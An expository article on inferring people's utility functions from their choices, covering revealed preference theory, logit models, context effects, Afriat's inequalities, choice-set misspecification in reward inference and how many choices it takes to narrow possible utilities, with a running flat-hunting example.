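# Inferring preferences from human choices when utilities depend on context

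## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they choose. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s. Transport researchers infer them from commuting, marketers from surveys, and AI researchers now from people's judgements of a machine's output. The observer assumes that the person chose the option they ranked highest, and infers the ranking from the choice.

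The ranking is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to every option, higher for options the person likes more. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) describes a utility as a single real number that takes in all the relevant benefits and drawbacks. The options a person could pick from on one occasion make up the choice set, which economists also call a menu. By convention the person picks exactly one option, so if they can choose nothing, the choice set must include that as an option.

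Numbers can represent a ranking only if it is orderly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the two usual conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. People can violate both. Someone violates completeness if they have no answer to whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A coffee drinker can violate transitivity when comparing a thousand cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between adjacent cups and so is indifferent between them, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No set of numbers fits those judgements.

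Now take a person looking for a flat. Each flat has a score for space and a score for cheapness, both from 0 to 10, and the person's utility for a flat is

U = w × space + (1 − w) × cheapness

where w, the weight on space, lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The observer can read both scores off the listing but cannot see w. A w of 1 belongs to someone who cares about nothing but space, a w of 0 to someone who would live in a cupboard to save on rent. Unknown numbers like w, which fix a person's utility function, are its utility parameters, and this function has only one. The formula is simple because it assumes a good deal. An extra point of space adds the same amount in a cheap flat as in an expensive one, and w stays put whatever other flats the person happens to see.

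### Samuelson's idea

Early economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure it accurately, and by the 1930s leading economists spoke only of how people rank their options. In a 1938 paper in the journal *Economica*, Paul Samuelson thought this change did not go far enough. He pointed out that economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, but they still relied on the rates at which a person would trade one good for another, and introspection is no better a guide to those. He proposed to "start anew" from observations of what people buy.

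Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson added a test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion. A shopper violates the axiom by buying a basket of apples in a week when a basket of pears costs less, then buying the pears in a week when the apples cost less. The choice set here is everything the shopper could afford.

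In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strengthened version of Samuelson's rule has the same implications for demand as a utility function, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the tools for deriving utility functions from choice data.

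Philosophers disagree about what a "preference" is. On one view, popular among economists, it is just a pattern in choices. Beck rejects this view, partly because of cases like that of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi paste believing it is avocado cream. The choice alone suggests that Sam likes wasabi, and anyone who uses it to predict Sam's next meal will probably be wrong. Beck also argues that if preferring vegetarian food is the same thing as choosing it, the preference cannot explain the choice. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, disputes the objection based on mistaken beliefs and argues that the choice-pattern view lets economists stay neutral about the psychology behind a choice. Beck replies that economists can stay neutral and still treat preferences as mental states if they define those states by their causal role. For inferring preferences in practice,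 this dispute matters less than what people believe their options are. On either view, an observer who is wrong about what Sam thought the options were will draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

### Prediction, recovery and welfare

People who collect choices want different things from them, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest aim is to predict the next choice. Bernheim and Rangel, two economists whom Beck quotes, describe the usual procedure, which is to write down a family of utility functions with unknown parameters, estimate the parameters from the choice sets with data, and then maximise the fitted function to forecast choices from new sets. For the flat-hunter, that means estimating w from last month's decisions and forecasting which of next week's listings the person will take. The fitted w need not correspond to anything in the person's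 head, as long as the forecasts are good.

Recovering the utility function requires more than describing choices, because the function has to remain accurate when behaviour changes. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. Even with a perfect description of how investors trade today, a government could not predict how they would trade under the tax without knowing their preferences. Similarly, "takes the largest flat under 900 euros" might describe someone's choices perfectly until rents double, after which predicting them requires something like w. Choices alone are never enough to recover preferences. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, note that a constant utility function, which gives every option the same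 number, is consistent with any record of purchases. The observer has to assume something, for instance that people like having more of a good, before the data can rule anything out.

Better forecasts of a person's choices do not show what is good for that person. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice, from considered preferences, the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many social media users complain about how heated online argument has become but keep engaging with posts that outrage them. Their clicks predict their next click very well but are poor evidence of what they would choose on reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers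 think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though a number defend refined versions of the idea. The philosopher Daniel Hausman criticises both defining welfare by preferences and defining preferences by choices. Asking people directly does not settle the question either, because the way they are asked affects their answers, as *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) points out.

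How much context matters depends on whether the observer wants to predict choices or give advice. Suppose the flat-hunter takes a larger, more expensive flat because the property agent showed a much worse one first. A forecaster only needs to include the effect of this trick in the model, but an adviser has to decide whether to respect the choice made after it or the one the flat-hunter would have made without it.

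### The logit model

People do not choose the same way every time, and an observer who treated every choice as proof of a strict ranking would be stuck at the first inconsistency. The standard remedy is the logit model, in which the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. For a choice set of A, B and C,

P(A) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)) + exp(U(C)))

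and likewise for the others. With only two options statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose A has utility 1 and B has utility 0. The exponentials are about 2.72 and 1, so the person picks A about 73% of the time and B about 27%, odds of roughly 2.7 to 1. If C is added, also with utility 0, A falls to about 58% and B and C get about 21% each, but A is still about 2.7 times as likely as B. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in their ratio and leaves exp(U(A) − U(B)), which does not depend on C. Adding or removing other options therefore leaves the relative odds of two options unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

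Under the logit model, a wider gap between utilities means the person picks the worse option less often. If people always took the best option, utilities of 1 and 0 would lead to the same behaviour as utilities of 100 and 0. AI researchers often call the model Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics, and multiply the utilities by a number β that stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes, choice is completely random at β = 0, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best option. In the example above, a β of 3 would turn odds of 2.7 to 1 into about 20 to 1.

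The psychologists Louis Thurstone, in 1927, and Duncan Luce, in 1959, built models in which people's choices are themselves random. Daniel McFadden, the economist whose 1974 paper made the logit model a standard tool, attributed the randomness to the observer's ignorance instead. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for McFadden's Nobel prize, explains that each person's utility has a part common to everyone with the same observed characteristics and a part the analyst cannot see. The person chooses the option with the highest utility. In the flats case, the unseen part might come from the morning light or a friend down the road. Both accounts can lead to the same formula, but they imply different things about an odd choice. In the psychologists' models, the person might well choose differently tomorrow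 with nothing changed, whereas McFadden's model implies that the person chose the best option for a reason the analyst missed.

IIA is convenient because it lets an observer pool choices from many different sets. Betancourt shows that under IIA, the probabilities for any smaller choice set follow from the ratios in the full one. But IIA fails in a well-known case. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and taking a blue bus, and the bus company adds a second bus that is identical except for its red paint. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the other half to divide between the buses. IIA requires the odds of car to blue bus to stay even, and since the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets a third of the commuters. The model fails because the buses share everything that matters to a traveller, including factors the analyst cannot see. In the expected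 outcome, the odds of car to blue bus change even though no commuter has changed their mind about cars. So a violation of IIA in the data does not by itself prove that one option has altered the value of another.

### Two kinds of context

A context effect is a change in how a person ranks two options that is caused by the other options or the circumstances, not by the two options themselves. The effects of other options and the effects of circumstances differ enough to need separate treatment.

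An option's utility can depend on context, including which other options are available. A person might prefer flat A to flat B when those are the only two available, but prefer B to A when a third flat is added. Experimenters have produced reversals of this sort, and a fixed utility for each flat cannot explain them.

The other source is everything surrounding the choice, including the wording of the question, the chooser's mood and the situation they are in. In an example from Thoma that Beck discusses, someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she wants steady nerves for an important meeting. The drinks and the menu are the same on both days. Betancourt warns that utilities can also shift with the order in which someone sees a series of choice sets, and between hypothetical and actual choices, which is one reason survey answers and sales figures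 may differ.

The two kinds of context differ mathematically. The tea drinker can satisfy IIA on both Monday and Tuesday with different utilities each day, and her choices look inconsistent only to someone who pools the days. But a third flat that reverses the chooser's ranking of the first two breaks IIA directly. Observers also often have a record of the other options, but rarely of the chooser's mood.

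An observer can always restore consistency by describing the options more finely, so that "tea before an important meeting" and "tea on a free day" become separate items. Thoma argues that choice theory needs descriptions this fine to make sense of someone whose choices vary with context. But each split leaves fewer observations per option, and the observer can learn about Tuesday from a choice on Monday only by assuming something about how the two are related. If the splitting goes far enough, no two choices involve the same options, and the observer can't predict the next choice even after explaining all the earlier ones.

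### Why AI researchers use the method

Nobody has managed to write down human values in a form a machine could follow, but choices are comparatively easy to collect. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, such as a driver's route, and looks for a reward function (AI's counterpart of a utility function) under which that behaviour would be close to the best available. Training on human feedback more often starts from comparisons, in which people mark the better of two outputs from an AI system. Developers use those marks to train a reward model that scores further outputs, and then train the system to score highly. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, both approaches assume that a person's behaviour approximately maximises a reward. Many recommender systems use a cruder version of this assumption, treating the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user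 finds most rewarding.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The sample is biased towards these results because they collected it from papers citing four influential works, most of them about training on human feedback. But those works shaped how developers train language models, so the bias is towards methods that people actually use.

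Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that alignment with a person's rewards assumes that preferences are static and independent of context. Some researchers inside the field have reached a similar view from their own data. In a 2024 paper that Smart and colleagues reviewed, Poddar and colleagues concluded that human preferences do not come from a single utility function and that they depend on context the system never observes.

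## Turning observed choices into inequalities

Suppose for now that the flat-hunter's weight on space, w, stays the same whatever else is on the market. An observer can then narrow w down in four steps: list the flats the flat-hunter could have taken, describe each by its attributes, write an inequality for each rejected flat, and fix a scale for the weights. Each inequality requires the chosen flat's utility to be at least as high as the rejected flat's.

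Say flat A scores 8 for space and 2 for cheapness, or (8, 2) for short, and flat B is (3, 8). Under the formula U = w × space + (1 − w) × cheapness, A has utility 2 + 6w and B has utility 8 − 5w. If the person takes A and turns down B, then

2 + 6w ≥ 8 − 5w, which means w ≥ 6/11, or about 0.545.

A few days later the person has to choose between A and a new flat, C, at (6, 5). C has utility 5 + w, and the person takes it:

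5 + w ≥ 2 + 6w, which means w ≤ 0.6.

At the start, w could be anything from 0 to 1. Two choices have narrowed it to between 0.545 and 0.6. The feasible region is the set of utility parameter values that agree with every choice so far. Each inequality is called a cut because it can remove part of that region, though some cuts remove nothing. For example, C beats B whenever w is at least 0.5, and the observer already knows that it is, so seeing the person choose C over B would add no information.

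The last step, fixing the scale, is necessary because doubling every weight doubles every utility and changes no choice. The flats formula fixes the scale by making its two weights add up to 1. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007), a paper on survey methods for marketers, makes the weights add up to 100. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf, 2026) divides every weight by the weight on money, which turns the others into amounts the person would pay. A tenant who takes 60 square metres for 900 euros a month when 40 square metres cost 700 pays 200 euros more for 20 extra square metres, and so values each extra square metre at 10 euros a month or more. Fixing the scale also rules out setting every weight to zero, which would fit any choices.

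### The shape of the feasible region

If the choice set contains J options, one choice yields J − 1 inequalities, one for each rejected option. If A, B and C had all been available at once, choosing C would have shown that w is at least 0.5 (from rejecting B) and at most 0.6 (from rejecting A). That single choice would have narrowed w almost as far as the two separate ones did, but the observer couldn't have inferred from it whether A or B ranked second.

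With more attributes there are more weights, but each inequality has the same form. The observer multiplies each weight by the difference between the chosen and rejected options on that attribute, adds the results and requires the total to be at least zero. Because utility is linear here, the weights that make the total exactly zero form a straight boundary, which is a line for two weights and a plane for three. The weights that satisfy the inequality lie on this boundary or to one side of it, in a region called a half-space. The feasible region is the set of weights that lie in every half-space, and it is a convex polyhedron, a shape with flat sides and no dents. For someone who cares about space, cheapness and quiet, the possible weights fill a triangle, and each choice rules out the weights on one side of a straight line across it.

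Convexity means that if two sets of weights both fit the choices, so does any average of the two. The region has no holes or separate pieces, so linear programming can quickly find the highest and lowest values of any linear quantity within it. Banzhaf uses this to put upper and lower limits on what people would pay for a policy without choosing one set of weights. An observer can predict choices in the same way. A new flat at (5, 6) has utility 6 − w, which lies between 5.4 and about 5.45 for the flat-hunter, while C lies between about 5.55 and 5.6, so the observer can predict that this person will prefer C without knowing w exactly.

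Sometimes the region has no limit in one direction. If a tenant always takes the largest flat, regardless of rent, the choices set a minimum on what a square metre is worth to that person but no maximum. Banzhaf suggests imposing a defensible cap in such cases and flagging any result that equals it, since the researcher chose that number.

### What the inequalities leave open

An inequality does not record how strongly the person preferred the chosen option. The observer writes down the same inequality whether the person agonised between A and B or decided in a second. Further choices can narrow the range of A's lead over B, but that range depends on the formula used for utility. Under the formula here, the lead is 11w − 6, so once w is known to be between 0.545 and 0.6, the lead must be between 0 and 0.6 points. Cubing every utility would change the differences in utility between flats without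 changing any choice.

The inequalities also allow for ties. At w = 6/11, A and B have the same utility, and the person might have picked between them at random. The observer keeps that value in the feasible region because they can't tell from the choice alone whether the person preferred one option or was indifferent.

An observer can't learn the weight a person puts on an attribute that never varies. If every flat the person saw was on a quiet street, the difference in quiet is zero in every inequality, and the weight on quiet could be anything. Attributes that always vary together cause a milder problem. If the flats with balconies are exactly the ones on high floors, the observer can learn what a balcony and a high floor are worth together, but not how to divide that value between them.

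Attributes that affect the choice but are missing from the data cause a bigger problem. Suppose the person turns down A for a flat at (7, 1), which is both smaller and more expensive, because it gets the morning sun. The observer, who has no data on sunlight, writes 1 + 6w ≥ 2 + 6w. No value of w satisfies this, so the feasible region is empty. This happens with real data. Banzhaf cites a 2005 study in which Patrick Bajari and Lanier Benkard examined computer purchases. They recorded 19 characteristics of each machine and still found that no error-free linear utility function could account for more than half of their data.

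### Dropping the formula

An empty region can also mean that the formula is wrong. Someone who wants either a very big flat or a very cheap one, and dislikes compromises, might choose A over C one day and B over C the next. The first choice requires w to be at least 0.6 and the second requires it to be at most 0.5, so no w fits both. The choices are still consistent, because utilities of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C explain them both.

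To find out whether any utility function fits a set of choices, the observer can draw an arrow from each chosen option to each option it was chosen over. For a finite number of options, a utility function exists if and only if no loop of arrows contains a strict preference. For example, if A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and C is strictly better than A, then A's utility would have to be greater than itself. If there is no such loop, the observer can build a utility function by treating options in the same loop as tied, ordering the options so that all other arrows point downwards, and numbering them from the bottom up, with tied options sharing a number. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, Quah and Tang (2026) trace the general condition for a consistent ranking to a 1976 paper by Suzumura.

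The word "strict" matters because a loop of weak preferences doesn't show that the preferences are inconsistent. Someone who takes A over B, B over C and C over A may find all three equally good. So the observer needs a way to tell when a preference is strict. One way is to assume that people always prefer more of a good thing, so that A must be strictly better than a flat at (7, 1). Another is to ask for every option the person would be happy with. In a 1966 theorem that Dziewulski and colleagues describe, Marcel Richter assumed that the observer sees all the acceptable options in each choice set, which makes anything left out strictly worse than anything included.

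Economists often assume that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of the two. This is weaker than assuming the linear formula, but it still rules out the person who dislikes compromises. A flat halfway between A and B would score (5.5, 5), so it must be at least as good as whichever of A and B the person likes less. C, at (6, 5), is larger and just as cheap, so anyone who likes space must find it at least as good as the halfway flat. Someone who likes space and has convex preferences therefore cannot strictly prefer both A and B to C.

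Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a general test. Any finite list of options has a worst one. Under convexity, every mixture of the listed options is at least as good as that worst option, and so is anything known to be at least as good as one of the mixtures. If every option on the list is known to be strictly better than something in this larger collection, none of them can be the worst, so no convex preference fits. Checking every list would take far too long, because 20 options that are each known to be strictly better than something can form about a million lists. Quah and Tang show how to discard options in rounds so that 20 checks are enough.

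### Purchases under a budget

A shopper can usually afford too many bundles to list, so we use prices to identify the alternatives. As in Samuelson's test, the bundle bought is revealed preferred to any bundle that cost no more. If the other bundle cost strictly less, the preference is strict, since a shopper who liked it just as much could have done better by buying it and spending the change on more of something.

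The generalized axiom of revealed preference applies the rule about loops to purchases by forbidding any chain in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Samuelson's weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, while the generalized axiom covers chains of any length. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, the two axioms are equivalent when there are only two goods, so longer chains matter only with three or more.

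By Afriat's theorem, passing this test is enough for a utility function to exist. To build one, the observer looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility u(t) for the bundle bought, and a positive number λ(t) for the utility of an extra euro at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, these have to satisfy

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t).

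These are the Afriat inequalities. If bundle s would have cost 5 euros more than what the shopper bought on occasion t, its utility can be higher by at most 5 euros' worth. If it would have cost less, its utility must be lower. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom exactly when there are numbers that satisfy these inequalities, and linear programming can find them.

Take again the shopper who buys whichever fruit costs more: one apple in a week when apples cost 3 euros and pears cost 2, and one pear the next week, when the prices are the other way round. Each time the rejected fruit was a euro cheaper, so the inequalities are

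u(pear) ≤ u(apple) − λ(1)

u(apple) ≤ u(pear) − λ(2)

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2), which is impossible because both λs are positive. The shopper has violated the generalized axiom.

But Dziewulski and colleagues use these same numbers to show that a violation need not mean the shopper is inconsistent. If the shop sells only whole fruit, 3 euros will buy one apple or one pear but not both, and someone who likes them equally might pick either. The shopper has wasted a euro each week but has never passed up a better bundle. The objection no longer applies if the shopper could have spent that euro on something else sold in any quantity.

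Now suppose that the shopper buys the cheaper fruit each week, a pear in the first and an apple in the second. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. To compute the theorem's utility function from these numbers, we price a basket at each week's prices, take the lower total and subtract 2 euros. The apple and the pear each get a utility of 0, and the function accounts for both purchases. But the other fruit was too expensive both times, so the shopper never revealed a preference between them and could not have failed the test. Passing is good evidence of consistent preferences only if the budgets gave the shopper a chance to fail.

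The utility function from Afriat's theorem is always concave, which roughly means that each additional unit adds no more benefit than the one before. When each good has a constant price per unit, the theorem shows that if some utility function that always rises with more goods fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one does too. Such data therefore can't reveal whether the shopper's real utility function is concave. Quah and Tang point out that when the price per unit varies, as under some pricing schemes, convex preferences can require more than the generalized axiom.

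Afriat's function is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (Grześkiewicz, 2025) presents a method, PEARL, that fits a smoother one. It first checks the purchases against the generalized axiom. If they fail, it adjusts them using an efficiency index, which measures how far the shopper's budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to vanish (to two-thirds, in the case of the apple and the pear). It then takes a trial utility function and calculates the least the shopper could have spent to reach the utility of each bundle bought. If that is less than the shopper actually spent, the trial function is wrong, and the method changes it to close the gap.

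In a simulation with two goods and 160 purchases, a neural network restricted to concave functions and fitted in this way had an average prediction error of 0.009 units, compared with 1.98 for the best of seven standard machine-learning methods. When Grześkiewicz added random noise, the errors were 0.24 and 1.86. The simulated shoppers had a concave utility function, so these results show how well the method works when its main assumption is true. The method also assumes that tastes do not change.

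Banzhaf shows that much of an estimate's precision can come from the assumed formula. In a survey, residents of the southern Appalachian mountains had chosen between plans to repair acid rain damage to streams, forests and bird populations. An earlier type of analysis, using a logit model that lets tastes vary between people, put the average household's value for one set of improvements at $49. Banzhaf dropped the formula and kept only some general assumptions, such as that people prefer more of each improvement and like mixtures, and the estimate became a range from $44 to $210. The method did not have to allow for any error in the choices of 88% of households, so the range is wide mostly because an observer who assumes less can infer little from a few choices.

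### When the observer has the wrong choice set

The observer learns from a choice only by comparing it with what the person rejected. Choosing A over B shows that w is at least 0.545. Choosing A over C would show that w is at least 0.6, and choosing A over a flat at (7, 1) would show nothing about w, since A is better in both respects. An observer who saw only that the person took A could not tell these cases apart.

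The choice set is therefore an assumption, and it can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

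With strict inequalities between utilities, wrongly believing that one extra option was available can be enough to exclude the true value of w. Suppose w is 0.56, and the person took A when only A and B were available. An observer who believes C was also available will add the cut w ≥ 0.6. When the person later takes C over A, the observer adds w ≤ 0.6 and wrongly concludes that w is exactly 0.6. Forgetting an option is safer, because the observer only misses a cut, so the feasible region is larger than it should be but still contains the true value.

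But an imagined option does no harm if the person would have rejected it. Suppose the observer imagines a flat at (4, 7) in place of C. At w = 0.56 the person does prefer A to this flat, so the resulting cut, w ≥ 0.556, is correct and slightly tighter than the one from B, even though the person never made the comparison.

Freedman and colleagues tested the effects of such errors in simulation. A robot had to cross a grid, with lava on some squares, to reach a goal. A simulated person, who knew the true penalties for touching lava and for taking longer, demonstrated the best route from a limited choice set. The robot then inferred those penalties using the logit model, once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did under the true penalties when it learned from the wrong set instead of the real one, so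 negative regret means that the error helped.

They sorted the errors by how the two choice sets overlapped and by whether the person had access to the best route in either set. Each type had 24 trials, six on each of four grids.

| Routes the robot assumed the person had | Did the person have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones, plus extras | Yes | −0.04 |
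| Some of the real ones, plus extras | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones, plus extras | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones, plus extras | No | 2.059 |

When the person had the best route, errors about the choice set made almost no difference on average. The person took that route, so it really was better than anything the robot imagined, just as A was better than the flat at (4, 7). The effects in the first two rows are equal and opposite because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the real one.

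The serious harm came when the robot both imagined a better route than any the person had and overlooked some of the real ones. Regret varied widely around the average. The median was zero for every type of error, but the worst case of this type reached 24.7, against 1.6 for the type in the row above. In one example, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the other bad route and imagined several that were shorter and safer, so the person seemed to have chosen the worst route in its set. It concluded that the person wanted to touch lava and take as long as possible, when in fact the person wanted the opposite.

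With strict inequalities, extra rejected options can only shrink the feasible region and make the observer more certain. In the experiment, however, the robot became less certain on average when it imagined extra routes and the person already had the best one, and more certain when it overlooked routes. This can happen because no choice completely rules out any preferences under the logit model, so an extra option may weaken a conclusion that the others supported.

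Freedman and colleagues chose these sets at random, but real people's blind spots aren't random, so they also tested a more realistic mistake on a fifth grid. There, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. That one route led to a regret of 0.67, about three times the average for errors of its type in the random trials.

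Other work suggests that how much such errors matter depends on how the observer models choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a theoretical result by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who found that inference is not robust to any error in the model of the person if it assumes perfect choices, but can tolerate several kinds if it uses the logit model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, however, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to how people really behaved, so correcting the choice set is worthwhile even if the rest of the model remains imperfect.

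When an observer gives people two options to compare, the choice set is known, though people may still overlook something about one of the options. The problem is greater with demonstrations and everyday behaviour, where the observer has to guess what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because it is less likely to leave out the real options and cause the worst kind of error. But this would not have helped with the peanuts, where the shopper saw just one bag and the robot's mistake was to assume too many options. A larger set protects against learning the exact opposite of the truth only if the person compared at least two options. Freedman and colleagues also propose that robots look for choices that seem implausible given the assumed set, and ask the person what the options were.

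## How many choices it takes to narrow the possible utilities

If the observer knows every choice set, the flat-hunter never makes a mistake, and the utility parameters never change, then the flat-hunter's two choices narrow w from a range of 1 to a range of about 0.055, which is 18 times smaller. This much narrowing was lucky. Before the choice between A and C, w could still be anything from 0.545 to 1, and C was the better flat only if w was below 0.6. If every value in that range was equally likely, there was an 88% chance that the flat-hunter would take A and the observer would learn very little.

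### How much one answer can reveal

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two options gives at most one bit on average. The flat-hunter's choice of C gave about three bits because it cut the range to roughly an eighth, but A, the more likely choice, would have given only 0.2. Weighted by probability, the two choices average about half a bit. A question with its boundary in the middle of the range would have given one bit with either answer.

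A single choice among J options gives at most log2 J bits of information about the person's utilities, which is two bits for four options and three for eight. Someone choosing among eight flats can give only eight different answers, so the observer can sort the possible utilities into at most eight groups, even though the choice yields seven inequalities. A full ranking of the eight flats would give up to about 15 bits.

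An observer needs log2 10, or about 3.3, bits to shrink the range of a single weight to a tenth, where each bit halves the range. With d free weights, the feasible region has d dimensions, and shrinking it tenfold in every direction divides its volume by 10^d. This takes about 3.3d perfect halvings, or 33 for ten weights. Each further decimal place takes another 33. If every question offered four options and split the region into equal quarters, half as many questions would be enough.

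So the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of weights, even though the factor by which the volume must shrink grows exponentially. For a stable utility function with a known formula, a few dozen good questions narrow the possible utilities considerably.

### Cuts through the centre of gravity

Halving the region exactly is hard, because the observer has to find two options whose boundary divides it into equal volumes. It is easier to cut through the region's centre of gravity, which is the average of all the weights still possible. To do this, the observer needs two options that a person with those average weights would find equally good. At the start, when w could be anything from 0 to 1, the centre is 0.5, and flats B and C are such a pair.

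A cut through the centre of a line segment always leaves half of it, but in two dimensions a cut through the centre of gravity may leave more. For example, the possible weights on space, cheapness and quiet form a triangle, whose centre of gravity lies a third of the way up from any side. A cut through the centre parallel to that side slices off a smaller triangle with two-thirds of the height and 4/9 of the area. If the person's answer rules out the smaller triangle, 5/9 of the region remains. *Splitting a convex set through its center* (Cook, 2009) does the same calculation for any number of dimensions, d. The piece sliced off has d/(d + 1) of the height and therefore (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume. This fraction is 27/64 for a tetrahedron and falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368, as d grows.

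Any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side, as Grünbaum proved in *Partitions of Mass-Distributions and of Convex Bodies by Hyperplanes* (1960). Grünbaum starts by supposing that some cut leaves less than this on one side. He first replaces each slice parallel to the cut with a round slice of the same volume. He then replaces the whole region with a cone that has the same volume on each side of the cut and its tip on the smaller side. This can only move the centre of gravity towards the tip, so a parallel cut through the cone's own centre of gravity leaves a piece at the tip that is no larger than the original small piece. But that piece has exactly (d/(d + 1))^d of the cone's volume, by the same calculation as for the triangle, which contradicts the supposition.

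A cut through the centre of gravity leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or about 63%, whichever option the person picks. Five such cuts leave at most about a tenth, so about 5d cuts always achieve at least the same reduction as 3.3d perfect halvings. For ten weights (d = 10), that means about 50 questions instead of 33.

Most cuts divide the region more evenly than the guarantee requires. According to *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024), only cones reach the worst case, and any region that comes close to it must be nearly a cone. Even then, some cuts through a cone's centre split it evenly. If the region is symmetric about its centre, every cut through that point halves it.

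### Small regions can be long

A small volume does not mean the observer knows every weight precisely. Suppose there are two weights, each between 0 and 1. Shrinking the region tenfold in both directions leaves a square with sides of 0.1 and an area of 0.01. A strip 1 long and 0.01 wide has the same area, but it leaves the observer knowing one weight to within 0.01 and nothing about the other. Seven questions about the same weight would produce roughly this strip, even if each one halved the region perfectly. With ten weights, the region can shrink to about a ten-billionth of its original volume when the observer knows nine weights to within 0.08 and the tenth could still be anything from 0 to 1.

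Grünbaum's theorem doesn't prevent this because it limits only the region's volume. But it applies to cuts in every direction, so the observer can cut the region across its longest side if suitable options exist. When balconies and high floors always come together, no such options exist, and every question leaves the region stretched out in the direction that keeps the sum of the two weights constant.

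How much a long region of possible utilities matters depends on what the observer wants to do. An architect deciding whether to add balconies to a ground floor needs to know the weight people give to balconies separately from the weight they give to high floors. Someone who only forecasts which existing flats people will take doesn't need to separate the two weights, as long as balconies and high floors keep occurring together. For forecasting, counting wrong predictions makes more sense than measuring the region.

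### Choices that merely happen

An observer who watches purchases instead of asking questions can't control which options people choose between. *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (Birge, Li and Sun, 2022) points out that if every purchase is consistent with the same set of utilities, a hundred purchases narrow the possibilities no further than one does. If the purchases come from customers with different utilities, there may be no single utility that explains them all.

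Even when the boundaries vary, most choices add no information about w. Suppose the flat-hunter chooses between random pairs of flats whose boundaries are scattered evenly between 0 and 1. After m choices, the gap between the nearest boundaries on either side of the true w averages about 2/m. Narrowing the gap to 0.01 therefore takes about 200 choices, whereas seven would be enough if each boundary fell in the middle of the remaining range. Only a boundary inside the gap narrows it, and random boundaries fall there less often as the gap shrinks.

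Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, proved that the same pattern holds for linear utilities with any number of goods. In their model, prices and a budget are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the buyer chooses the best affordable bundle of d goods. An observer watches some purchases and then predicts later ones. The error rate ε is the probability that, for a new draw of prices and budget, the predicted bundle is worth less to the buyer than the best affordable one. To reach error rate ε with high confidence, the observer needs on the order of d/ε purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better for every distribution.

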